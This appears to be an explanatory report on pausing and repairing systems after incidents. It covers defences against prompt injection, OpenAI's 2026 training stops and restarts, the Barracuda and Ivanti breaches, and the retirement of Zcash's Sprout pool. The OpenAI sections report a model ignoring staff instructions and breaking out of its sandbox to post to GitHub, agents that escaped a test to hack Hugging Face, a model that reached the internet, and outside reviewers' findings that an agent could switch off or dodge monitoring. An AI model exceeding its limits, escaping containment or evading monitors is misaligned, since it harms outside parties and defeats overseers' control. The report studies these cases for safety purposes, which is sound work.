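The hidden line about the customer list now has no effect because the program contains no step that sends the list anywhere. Nobody had to recognise the line as an attack, so rewording it doesn't help the attacker. The check in step 4 rejects a false account number, but a false amount passes unless the owner has also set a rule for amounts.

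Of the ten defences that Ma and colleagues tested, CaMeL was the most effective overall, but on four of the five models it also caused the largest drop in usefulness, measured as the share of ordinary tasks an agent completes when not under attack. DRIFT, which also restricts an agent's actions, cut this share from 70% to 46% on Claude Haiku 4.5. Progent and ROPE reduced it by at most 7 percentage points and still kept the success rate of attacks at or below 11% for every type of task. Several of the researchers who ran the comparison also created ROPE, so an independent test would be welcome. The two filters in the earlier table gave weaker protection but still cut usefulness by a quarter to a half.

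Some of CaMeL's drawbacks come from having to write the program before seeing any data. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, found that developers had to describe the format of every tool's output in advance to get reasonable results. The paper treats this as a modest job that developers do once for each set of tools. *ToolFence* (2026) found that CaMeL was also significantly slower than simple filters, partly because writing a program takes more text than choosing a tool in the ordinary way.

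Vague requests are harder for these designs to handle. If the owner tells the assistant to do everything on a to-do list that it will find online, the list's contents must determine the assistant's actions, which these designs exist to prevent. Agents are also most vulnerable to attack on such requests. The 88% success rate against GPT-4o-mini was for tasks of this kind, while the 43% was for tasks where the user had spelled out what to do. An owner who wants the protection has to give more precise instructions or approve more steps herself.

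### What such a design guarantees

If its policy is right and its code works, a design like CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text can't cause an action the policy forbids, even if the text completely fools the model that reads it. No filter or retrained model offers a comparable guarantee. CaMeL's protection is similar to that of Zcash's turnstile, which limits what can leave a pool but doesn't detect forged coins.

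The guarantee depends on the code that enforces it, which can have ordinary software flaws. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) identifies three further gaps. CaMeL treats the user's first request as trusted, so a user who pastes in text from a malicious website may give an attacker control of the plan. An attacker may also manipulate the system's final answer to the user. And information can leak indirectly, such as through how long a step takes. The paper lists as future work a machine-checked proof that secret data can't influence public output. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked permission frameworks for agents third in importance among AI security priorities, and formal verification of security properties ninth.

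These designs also don't ensure that the model's answers are true. If a supplier's email causes the second model to report falsely that a delivery has arrived, the assistant may pass this on and the owner may pay for timber she never received. The designs also do little against jailbreaks where the answer itself is harmful, such as instructions for making a weapon. Operators still depend on filters, retraining and quick repair for those.

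Many systems ask a person to approve anything the policy doesn't clearly allow. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions. An owner who sees two requests a day will probably read them, but one who sees 60 may start approving them without reading them, and so approve a payment to the wrong account.

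## How have AI companies stopped their systems, and what let them restart?

The furniture maker can switch her assistant off. A company that builds AI models has more to decide, because it may be training one model, using another internally and selling a third, and it can stop any one of these without stopping the others. OpenAI stopped parts of its research or internal work several times in 2026. It has published a lot about what it repaired each time, but much less about how good a repair had to be before work could resume.

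### Training, internal use and public products

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into three stages. During research, OpenAI trains and tests the model in sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep it away from other systems. In internal deployment, employees use the model for their own work, and in external deployment, customers use it.

Withdrawing a public product takes a service away from customers, while stopping a training run mostly affects the company, by delaying its research. Stopping during training is also often more urgent, because a model in training may be more dangerous than a finished one. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that such a model may not have completed its safety training. Four stops at OpenAI in 2026 all affected training, testing or internal use.

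| Date | Trigger | What stopped | What changed | Basis for the restart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before 20 July | A long-running model ignored restrictions | Employees' access to it | New tests, more training, a monitor for whole sessions | In a replay of past failures, the safeguards missed only minor ones |
| July to August | Agents in a test hacked Hugging Face | Training of models meant for release, for two weeks, and other research | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring | Each piece of work had to meet new security rules |
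| From 7 August | OpenAI could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in its Astra model | Astra work that fell short of stricter rules | Work moved to more secure environments | The stricter rules were in place |
| 20 September to 1 October | A model in training reached the internet | Training and internal use of the most capable models | Software patches, tighter networks, better monitoring and shutdown | Tests found no easy way out that also escaped the monitors |

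### The long-running model

In the first half of 2026, some OpenAI employees were using a model that was built to work on a single problem for very long periods and had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the same persistence caused trouble. In one test, staff told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat program, but the public benchmark it was working on came with instructions to post results on GitHub, a website for sharing code. The model followed the benchmark's instructions. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them, but this one spent about an hour finding a weakness that let it post to GitHub.

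OpenAI soon closed the public entry, but other people had already seen the method. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by a rival company's model. The leak did little harm because the method was only a better way to train a small model, but OpenAI couldn't undo it.

OpenAI's existing controls checked one action at a time. If the furniture maker's assistant opens the customer list, saves a copy and writes to a stranger, each action may pass its check even though together they leak the list. OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that reviews the whole session and can halt it until the user has reviewed it. OpenAI also built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done.

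Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards on. It reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions and that the ones they missed were all low severity. Several weeks after restoring limited access, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention.

Real failures make good test cases, but OpenAI had also used observed failures to design the repair, so the replay is weak evidence of how the system would handle new kinds of failure. The model doesn't always repeat its actions, and OpenAI acknowledges that a replayed session may not contain the original bad action. "Low severity" is also a matter of judgement. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command that would have stopped every program it had permission to stop on that machine, and the command did no damage only because it timed out.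 Someone who grades failures by their potential harm would call that serious.

### After the Hugging Face attack

In July, OpenAI agents broke out of a test of their hacking ability and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also hacked four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI had left the usual safeguards off because it expected the sandbox to contain the agents, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI later concluded from its own tests that the safeguards in its products at the time would have prevented the attack. In its technical report on the incident, it also conceded that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

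OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a stop in several stages:

1. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most capable models in research wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet.
2. It opened a narrower and more secure way to run code, then decided case by case which work could resume.
3. For two weeks it halted reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training rewards success, on its latest models intended for release.
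4. It held back its largest planned run for longer, while smaller training runs and tests went ahead.

Fortune reports that work on products for customers continued. The most drastic measures applied to the research prototype involved in the attack, which OpenAI (2026) deactivated, encrypted and barred researchers from using. Encryption preserves the evidence, but a comment under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, an outside report on the attack, questioned why OpenAI should permanently keep its own researchers away from the model. They could, for instance, use it to check whether the new safeguards would have stopped it.

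Under the new rules, OpenAI isolates any work that runs code written by a model, and has designed its networks so that a single break-in shouldn't open a path to the internet. It also extended its monitoring, which had not covered every training run that used tools. Simple detectors now inspect the model's internal activity continuously and pass anything suspicious to a slower, more thorough automated review. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers.

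OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system finding something worrying. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is false; otherwise, they are expected to pause the work. This is a good rule because staff don't need to prove that something is wrong before pausing the work. But the work could continue for an hour before it is paused, about as long as the long-running model took to find a weakness in its sandbox.

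### Astra

While this work was under way, OpenAI was testing a new model called Astra. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had a "critical" level of hacking ability. At that level, a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

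Eleven days later, much of the Astra work had yet to move to more secure environments. OpenAI moved safety research first, which made sense because it could help show whether the rest was safe to resume. It restarted the largest training run on 28 August and confirmed Astra's critical rating on 1 September.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports some results from the tests before release. In one test, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face attack and placed tempting targets in a simulated environment to see whether a model would attack them instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to reach the targets in 56% of runs without production safeguards, while Astra never tried.

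That is a large improvement, but how much a clean result shows depends on the number of tests. A model that attacks the targets 3% of the time still has about a 5% chance of passing all of 100 independent tests. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test.

The results are weaker evidence for the restart than for the release. The training run that OpenAI restarted on 28 August was for future versions of Astra, and further training could change how they behave. For those versions, OpenAI had to rely more on the sandbox and the monitors.

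### Training without the internet

OpenAI's most ambitious repair was to redesign how it trains its most capable models. It removed live internet access from training and built what it calls an "offline world", a stored copy of parts of the web where a model can still learn to search, browse and use applications. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that agents may communicate only with other authorised agents. If the separation holds, a model in training can't attack an outside company, even if no filter recognises the attempt.

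The separation failed on 20 September, when a model found a configuration error and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI again paused its most advanced training and says it resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Some news reports, such as NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, date the failure to 2 September, which would make the pause 29 days long, but OpenAI's statement, quoted in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Is Now Training Its Most Advanced Models Without The Internet* (2026), gives the 20th.

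The same statement shows that the offline world already existed when the model got out of it. The pause was for repairing that world, although news coverage in October tended to present it as the outcome of the pause. Business Standard reports that OpenAI had kept a few connections for measurements, logging and authentication. The design was therefore never fully sealed, and its safety depended on the software behind each connection.

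During the pause, OpenAI assigned teams of agents, running on its strongest hacking models, to look for weaknesses. The agents found a way to get limited internet access through almost every remaining service. They also found ways to escape from virtual machines (simulated computers that isolate one program from another) and to communicate between tasks that were meant to be separate. The same exercise revealed the flaw in Brotli. OpenAI patched software, tightened network restrictions and added checks for agents that try to work together.

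In the statement that The Tribune quotes, OpenAI says it found no way onto the internet that was both easy for agents to use and hidden from its monitors. Routes that are hard to use, or that are easy but would set off an alarm, may therefore remain. That may be an acceptable risk if the monitors work and staff respond quickly, but it is a weaker guarantee than the phrase "offline world" suggests. The next model may also find a route that the current ones missed, so OpenAI has reserved computing power to keep testing.

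OpenAI will keep the offline world until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget notes that the company hasn't described them. The offline world only delays a model's first contact with live websites, so a fault that only live websites trigger may first appear in internal use or with customers. By then the model should have finished its safety training and be monitored, so the delay is probably still worthwhile.

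### What outsiders were able to check

OpenAI's restarts depended heavily on its monitors, and two outside researchers examined an earlier version of them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. According to *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), the two could read the company's code, internal documents and monitor settings, and they interviewed about a dozen staff. The researchers investigated how much of the agents' activity OpenAI monitored and whether an agent could switch the monitoring off.

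METR estimated that only 75% to 94% of the internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. A monitor that catches 90% of the harmful actions it checks would catch about 85% of all harmful actions at 94% coverage, but only about 68% at 75% coverage. Coverage matters even more if an agent can choose to work where it isn't monitored. METR found two settings that could turn off monitoring for new agents, and a flaw that an agent could have used to keep hundreds of its recent actions from being monitored.

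These findings describe the system as of 21 July or earlier. OpenAI was already extending it during the visit, so the October version may be much better. OpenAI says it has fixed every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood state that they have not verified the fixes, so the public has only OpenAI's claim to rely on. To verify the fixes, outside testers would have to retry the original methods and close variants on the current system.

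According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. Evaluators had more freedom in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, except where noted, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions.

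A detailed account of how to evade a monitor would help anyone who wanted to do it, and AI companies worry that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals. These are reasons for secrecy, but they don't explain why an evaluator shouldn't be able to say that something important is missing. According to the comment on the earlier outside report, such work isn't independent at all, because OpenAI could edit it and refuse access next time. That seems too strong for the October review, since the evaluators published findings that embarrassed OpenAI. But the summary appeared on 22 October, three weeks after the second restart and eight weeks after the largest run resumed, which was too late for anyone else to question either decision before OpenAI made it.

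### The case for restarting in order to learn

OpenAI's main argument for restarting under limits is that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do. A company that waited for perfect tests would therefore wait indefinitely, and would learn less in the meantime. OpenAI's earlier tests had missed failures in the long-running model that appeared only when employees gave it real work. Because few people had access and OpenAI was monitoring the model, the company could stop it, learn from the failures and fix them. OpenAI also reports that when it improved the model's results on tests built from these incidents, the model behaved more safely in actual use.

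In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, thezvi quotes an OpenAI employee who thought it was a good sign for safety that the company took down a "well loved system" even though this slowed its own research. While thezvi agreed that the pause was good news, he objected to the method, arguing that a company that repeatedly patches only the latest problem is "sitting on a time bomb".

He worries that each round of repair removes only the failures that somebody noticed. The rest stay in the model and may do more harm when they appear if the model has become more capable. OpenAI responds by combining the patches with better monitoring and more general training, which should catch some failures it hasn't seen before.

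Limited use is a good way to learn about failures that are small, visible and reversible. The GitHub post was small and visible, but not reversible. If a model broke into another company through a route the monitors didn't cover, the failure might be none of these. Learning about the worst failures by experience would be too harmful, so OpenAI needs some other reason to believe they won't happen.

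### Setting the restart condition in advance

Critics have complained since July that AI companies define when to stop much more precisely than when to start again. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which defines "critical" ability, requires the company to halt development of a critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a critical standard. This requirement is circular unless OpenAI has already published the standard. Even if a committee follows the procedure perfectly, outsiders can't tell whether the safeguards are good enough.

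OpenAI's rules in August were more specific. They allowed a piece of research to resume once it had the required isolation and monitoring, which an engineer can check. But neither *Pacing model development* nor *Path to Astra* gives a test score that would have kept the largest run on hold.

A company can make the decision easier by restricting and restoring a system in steps. In 2023, O'Brien, Ee and Williams proposed a range of "deployment corrections", from limits on who may use a model, how often, for what purposes and with which features, to a complete shutdown. A company could reverse these steps one at a time and state beforehand what evidence each reversal requires. The furniture maker might let her assistant read invoices again after a week without incident, but keep payments off until an engineer had tested the new payment rules. OpenAI similarly restarted its research case by case.

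Another proposal, from Alaga and Schuett's 2023 scheme for coordinated pauses, is to set a stricter standard for restarting a model than for keeping it running. Suppose a company stops a model that breaks out of its sandbox in more than 1 in 1,000 test runs. If the company restarts the model as soon as the rate is just below that, a slight change in behaviour may force another stop. The company might instead require a rate below 1 in 10,000 before restarting.

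Such a low rate takes a lot of evidence to establish. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean runs is about e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is 3. The company would therefore need about 3,000 clean runs to be reasonably confident of a rate below 1 in 1,000, and about 30,000 for 1 in 10,000. For a model that works for a day at a time, 30,000 runs would take 30,000 days of model time, although many could run at once. The runs would also have to resemble real use. The acceptable rate depends on how much harm a single escape could do, which this calculation doesn't measure.

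### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It suits a restart because it connects each repair to the reason for believing that the whole system is now safe. For a training run, the main claim might be that the model will not harm anyone outside the company. Three smaller claims could support it:

- The model has no practical route to the internet.
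- If it finds one, the monitors will notice.
- Staff will then stop it before it does serious harm.

The escape on 20 September is evidence against the first claim, and the later tests are evidence about the repaired version. METR and Redwood's findings are relevant to the second claim, but they concern an older system. A timed drill would be evidence for the third. Laying out the argument this way makes it easier to see gaps, such as a monitor that covers training but not evaluations.

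OpenAI says it now includes large-scale attacks by its own agents in the safety cases it uses to decide whether advanced training can proceed. On 29 September, two days before the second restart, it published guidelines for reinforcement learning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists several, including records that agents can't alter, alarms that pause a run automatically, and limits on how far a model may recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI described safety cases there as "an aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities bring new complications. The guidelines don't cover internal or public use.

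Engineers can usually test an aircraft part until they know how often it fails. Nobody has comparable figures for an AI model's behaviour, and evidence about one model may not apply to its successor. A safety case that relies on attacks by today's best model could be out of date when the training run it was used to justify produces a better model.

Safety cases have also gone wrong in industries with much more experience of them. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 inquiry into the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft, which killed 14 people, found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and treated the exercise largely as paperwork. An AI company under pressure to resume training has a similar incentive to look for evidence that resuming is safe. A sensible protection is to pay a separate team to argue that the restart is unsafe, and to publish its best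 objections with the company's answers.

### Who else can order a stop?

OpenAI itself decided when to begin and end each of these pauses. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine a provider that refuses. This power is aimed at models on the European market, so it is of little use against a model still in training. In the United States, members of Congress were stepping up efforts in August to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lieu.

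A law that lets an official stop a model also has to specify who may restart it and on what evidence. An official without access to the company's code and staff would have to rely mostly on the company's own account. Even with that access, METR and Redwood's two researchers spent three weeks on a single monitoring system, which had begun to change before they finished.

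## How does an emergency measure lead to a lasting repair?

Pausing or patching a system limits the harm, but before the incident is over the operator still has to preserve evidence, find out whether anyone used the flaw, remove any intruder, restore the service in stages, and eventually retire whatever the repair replaced. Two cases from ordinary network security show how much of this work can remain after the flaw is patched.

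### Why the order of the work matters

Each of these jobs can undo another. Wiping a machine removes an intruder's programs but also destroys the record of what the intruder did, so investigators copy the disk and memory first. Restoring a backup made after the break-in can bring the intruder back. New passwords don't help much if the intruder can still read them as staff type them.

Lifting containment before removing the threat can also waste the effort that went into it, because the original danger returns. Gruetzemacher (2026) makes this point about AI systems that escape human control in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, adding that a contained system may have left dormant copies of itself on other devices. Gruetzemacher is planning for catastrophes that haven't happened, but human intruders did something similar to a line of email filters in 2023.

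### Barracuda: a patch with the intruders still inside

Barracuda Networks made the Email Security Gateway, a dedicated computer that checks an organisation's email for malicious software. When the gateway unpacked a bundle of attached files, it copied the file names into a command without checking them. An attacker could hide an instruction in a file name, and the gateway would run it when the email arrived, even if nobody opened the message. The furniture maker's attachment tool had the same kind of flaw.

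| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 10 October 2022 | Earliest known attack |
| 18 May 2023 | Barracuda learns of odd traffic from its appliances and hires Mandiant |
| 20 May | Barracuda patches every appliance |
| 21 May | Barracuda sends out a second fix, meant to shut the intruders out |
| 22 to 24 May | The intruders, with altered tools, target victims in at least 16 countries |
| 6 June | Barracuda tells affected customers to replace their appliances |
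| 3 August | Barracuda marks the incident as resolved "for most customers" |
| 23 August | The FBI reports that intrusions are continuing |

Barracuda released the first patch a day after it identified the flaw, but the intruders had already had more than seven months to install their own programs. Mandiant, which investigated the attacks, attributes them to a group spying for China (Larsen, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023, *Barracuda ESG Zero-Day Vulnerability (CVE-2023-2868) Exploited Globally by Aggressive and Skilled Actor*). The group disguised its programs as parts of Barracuda's software and used another program to hide some of them from the list of running programs. When Barracuda tried to remove them, the group changed at least nine components within days.

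On 2 June, the Government of British Columbia's *Barracuda Email Security Gateway Appliances Security Advisory* (2023) rated the risk critical and noted that a patch had addressed it. Four days later, Barracuda told customers to replace affected appliances "regardless of patch version level" (quoted in Krebs on Security, 2023). It said it still saw malicious activity on some appliances after several more patches. The company offered free replacements and said that about 5% of active appliances showed signs of a break-in.

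Outside experts guessed that the intruders had altered the firmware, the low-level software built into a device, where changes can survive a wipe. Even if they hadn't, replacing the appliances made sense. The security company Rapid7 counted roughly 11,000 of them on the internet, so 5% is about 550. If cleaning an appliance worked nine times out of ten, about 55 would still have an intruder, and nobody would know which ones.

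Replacing the appliance was not always enough, because the intruders had a program called Depthcharge that hid in saved settings and backups. Hive Pro's *Chinese Hacking Group Exploits Barracuda Zero Day* (2023) explains that it reinstalled itself when a customer restored a backup, so it could move to the replacement. According to TechTarget's *Mandiant reveals new backdoors used in Barracuda ESG attacks*, Mandiant first saw Depthcharge on 30 May, a week before the replacement notice, and concluded that the group had expected such a notice. Mandiant found it on only 2.64% of the compromised appliances, perhaps 15 machines on the same rough count, but the group had chosen these targets carefully, and they included government bodies and technology companies.

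The group also found passwords in emails stored on the appliances and used them to log in to people's webmail. Replacing the appliance doesn't stop intruders from using a stolen password, so the FBI's *Suspected PRC Cyber Actors Continue to Globally Exploit Barracuda ESG Zero-Day Vulnerability* (2023) told customers to take a forensic copy of the appliance, replace every password and certificate that had been on it, and look for signs that the intruders had moved further into the network. CISA's *Barracuda Networks Releases Update to Address ESG Vulnerability* (2023) also urged affected customers to search for signs of malicious activity.

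The FBI warned that the intruders had covered their tracks, so customers had to check network logs as well as the appliance. Many would have found that their logs didn't go back far enough. A customer that kept them for the standard 90 days could look back from 19 May only to mid-February, which left more than four months of possible intrusion unrecorded.

The FBI called Barracuda's patches "ineffective", while Mandiant found no sign that anyone had used the flaw to break into another appliance after 20 May. Tenable's *CVE-2023-2868* reports both findings without reconciling them. Most likely, the patch blocked new break-ins but did not remove intruders who were already inside. The FBI also said affected appliances were still vulnerable to the original exploit, but it published no evidence for this. Mandiant was working for Barracuda, which had an interest in the patch working, but Mandiant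 also had data from the whole fleet of appliances.

Barracuda could mark the incident as resolved in August partly because it had defined the incident narrowly. On its status page, Barracuda (2023) told customers that it had investigated only the appliance and that they should review their own networks. This division of work was reasonable because Barracuda had no access to those networks, but a customer that only replaced the appliance might still have had an intruder in its network.

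### Ivanti: disconnect, rebuild, reconnect

In January 2024, attackers were exploiting flaws in Ivanti's Connect Secure and Policy Secure, two gateways that control access to an organisation's network. On 19 January, CISA ordered US civilian agencies to take protective steps. On 31 January, its *Supplemental Direction V1* required them to disconnect every affected gateway by 11.59 p.m. on 2 February.

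CISA gave two main reasons for the order: some attackers had found ways around the earlier temporary measures, and some had removed so many traces that Ivanti's tool for detecting tampering could miss them. A patch alone would not have removed attackers who were already inside. SecurityWeek reports that Ivanti also missed its own timetable for the patches, began releasing them in stages on the day of the order, and disclosed two more flaws at the same time.

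The order also set out what an agency had to do before it could reconnect a gateway:

1. Export the settings.
2. Reset the device to its factory state.
3. Rebuild it and install a supported version of the software.
4. Load the settings again, and follow Ivanti's instructions for removing any temporary protection.
5. Cancel and replace the certificates, keys and passwords that the device had held or exposed.

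Agencies also had to assume that attackers had compromised the network accounts associated with the gateways. By 1 March they had to reset the passwords for those accounts twice and cancel existing logins. CISA required this even without proof that anyone had stolen the passwords, which was sensible because the attackers had erased much of the evidence. Zcash's developers faced a similar gap in the evidence when they opened Ironwood instead of relying on the patched pool.

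The conditions were out of date nine days later, when CISA's *Supplemental Direction V2* reported another flaw. Agencies that had already reconnected their gateways had until 12 February to install a new update, and they had to install later updates for these flaws within 48 hours of release. CISA also warned agencies to assume that a skilled intruder might survive a factory reset and stay dormant indefinitely.

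That warning undermines the second condition, but CISA kept the condition. It told agencies that continuing to use the gateways carried "significant risk" but let them decide whether to do so. Barracuda's customers got firmer advice for a similar problem. Loading the old settings in step 4 may be another weak point, given how Depthcharge spread, although CISA did not report that anyone had used Ivanti's settings in this way.

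CISA's rule for ending the incident was stricter than Barracuda's. The order stays in force until every agency with the affected software has taken every required step, unless CISA cancels it. Agencies had to report their progress on set dates, and CISA had to tell senior officials by 1 June what work remained. This reporting keeps unfinished work visible to someone with authority, but it relies largely on the agencies' own accounts.

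### How temporary measures become permanent

Most operators have no outside authority to keep the case open. Suppose that while the cafés refuse gift cards, one manager has staff record each balance in a notebook and phone the other branches before accepting a card. The complaints stop, so the owner no longer feels any urgency about the central ledger. Staff then start using the notebook for loyalty points, and the accountant comes to rely on it for the monthly figures. By spring, removing the notebook would disrupt both of those jobs, and nobody has been assigned to move them.

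Lido's single-use pauses spread to new contracts in much the same way before anyone proposed a permanent replacement. Each extension was reasonable on its own because those contracts needed protection too.

A repair can stall when responsibility for it is divided, even if everyone agrees on the repair. When Brotli's maintainers corrected their source code, nobody was responsible for telling the suppliers whose products contained the old copy. At Barracuda, the work was at least explicitly divided between the maker and the customer.

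It is hard to say how often this happens. Verizon's figures show that many flaws remain unpatched, but not how many organisations had a workaround in place or why they left the repair unfinished. The explanations here are based on individual cases and on how people can be expected to act under pressure.

### What keeps the work moving?

An expiry date, such as NIST suggested for workarounds, forces someone to decide whether to renew a temporary measure. Lido's experience suggests that these dates prompt action, since its token holders replaced the pause in time in 2024, but they approved only another temporary pause. Balancer's expired pause powers show the opposite danger, that a protection can lapse while it is still needed. An expiry date is therefore safer when the system stays closed if nobody acts. If the date removes a protection, someone should first have to confirm that it is no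 longer needed.

Naming an owner for the remaining work takes little effort and is probably useful, but there seems to be no good comparison of incidents with and without one, so the case for it is mostly common sense. In the café, one person would need the job of moving the loyalty points out of the notebook, along with the time and money to do it. Assigning the job to someone who still runs a branch full-time won't help.

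The Ivanti order is a good example of restart conditions written before the stop. The authority set specific conditions within days and published them in the same document as the order to disconnect. AI companies have been less specific about their restart conditions. Writing conditions in advance helps because the people who write them do not yet know how much they will want the system back. But the order also shows that conditions written in a hurry can soon be wrong, so they need a procedure for changing them and a record of why they changed. Nobody has compared advance conditions with conditions written afterwards, so it is unknown whether they lead to better repairs.

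Public deadlines have a mixed record. Ivanti missed its own, and its customers had to wait. CISA's deadline for disconnecting gave agencies a reason to finish the rebuild, because an agency that did nothing after disconnecting would have no service from its gateway. Under an ordinary patching deadline, an agency that does nothing still has a working service, but the flaw remains. CISA's two directions don't include figures on how many agencies met the dates, so this argument rests more on incentives than on observed results.

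### Closing Zcash's first pool

Retiring the old system is the last step, and it can take much longer than the repair. Zcash closed Sprout, its first shielded pool, in stages. In 2020, an upgrade called Canopy stopped new deposits under a rule that the security firm NCC Group (2020) had reviewed beforehand. Users could still withdraw funds for about six more years. During that time, every computer on the network still had to be able to verify Sprout payments, and it also had to enforce the deposit ban. The Zcash Foundation's *disabled_add_to_sprout_pool* describes the check that enforces the ban.

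The plan to close the exit from Sprout began with a complaint about complexity. In *Proposal to disallow v4 transactions and move all Sprout funds*, daira (2024) wrote that Zcash would soon have to support effectively four transaction formats and five circuits at the same time, too many for even an experienced developer to keep track of. daira proposed banning the old format that Sprout depends on, destroying the remaining Sprout coins, and crediting the same amount to a fund for the network's future.

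The next version, Hopwood's *Disallow version 4 transactions*, kept the ban but left the coins in existence, so that a later upgrade could make them spendable again. Hopwood warned holders that this might never happen and told them to move their coins without delay. The ban took effect on 5 November 2026 as part of an upgrade called NU7, with about 12,224 ZEC, less than 0.1% of the total, still in Sprout. Those coins were worth about $15m at the price The Block gave the next day.

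Some holders had probably lost any practical way to withdraw before the closing date. Hopwood pointed out that zcashd was the only maintained program with a wallet for Sprout, and the developers retired zcashd during the work on Ironwood. The network's rules still allowed withdrawals after that, but an ordinary holder would have struggled to make one. Anyone who announces a closing date for an old system should also check that people will have working software until then.

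### Should the exit ever close?

One reason for a firm cutoff is that old code remains a risk even when few people use it. Hopwood describes the Sprout pool as "essentially unused", but a flaw in the code that checks its payments could still affect every computer on the network. An attacker might send Sprout payments that are slow to check, and developers had little reason to make that code faster for a handful of users. Experts overlooked the flaw in Orchard, a pool they were studying closely, which gives more reason to suspect neglected code. Without a date, the last holders also have no particular reason to move their funds.

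The case for continuing to allow the old format is that some owners can't meet any deadline. A post on the Bitcoin Development Mailinglist gives the example of someone who holds a signed transaction that takes effect only on a future date. They may be unable to sign a new one because the keys are lost or held by a partner who refuses to help. If developers ban the old format, that person loses the money through no fault of their own. The post argues that such bans should apply only to new kinds of transaction, which people can choose to use. Heirs who haven't yet found a key could lose money in a similar way.

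The turnstile also limits the danger of leaving the exit from Sprout open, since a forgery there could have taken at most 12,224 ZEC from the pool's last holders. It does not reduce the work of maintaining the code or prevent attacks that slow the network.

The balance between these arguments depends on how many of the remaining coins still have an owner who can use them, and nobody knows that number for Sprout. If it were one in ten, the cutoff would have cost those owners about $1.5m, and maintaining and securing the code for several more years might have cost more. Sapling, the next pool, held roughly 400,000 ZEC in late 2026. A tenth of that would be 40,000 ZEC, worth about $50m at the early November price, so the Sprout cutoff is a poor precedent for Sapling.

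Developers also want people out of Sapling because the long-term plan is to freeze every pool whose coins owners could not safely recover once quantum computers break today's cryptography, and to do so before such computers exist. *Sapling withdraw-only discussion kickoff*, a forum post from April 2026, proposed letting coins leave the pool but not enter it. By November, developers were publicly urging holders to move out of Sapling.

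For holders who can't move their coins, a freeze with no way to recover them is as bad as a theft. Since the turnstile already protects everyone outside the pool, the quantum argument for a cutoff depends mainly on how many people would move their coins in time because of the deadline. It is hard to estimate that number from Sprout, because nobody can tell how many of its last coins belonged to people who had ignored the warnings and how many had no living owner.

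Hurrying users to move their coins can also lead them into a flawed pool. The April post said Orchard would soon be safe enough to leave coins in for ten years or more. Anyone who promptly followed its advice would have moved coins from Sapling, which had no known forgery flaw, to Orchard, where Taylor Hornby found one the following month. In an earlier forum debate, *Do you support deprecating Sprout?*, a participant had warned that none of Zcash's pools was designed for long-term storage.

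Closing Sapling to deposits soon is easy to justify because existing holders can still withdraw their coins and the number of coins at risk stops growing. Withdrawals should probably stay open longer than Sprout's last holders might have liked to wait for a fix, with a closing date announced years ahead and wallet software that works until then. If developers promise to restore access after a freeze, someone will have to keep and test the old code, so the cutoff will save less of the maintenance work that justified it.
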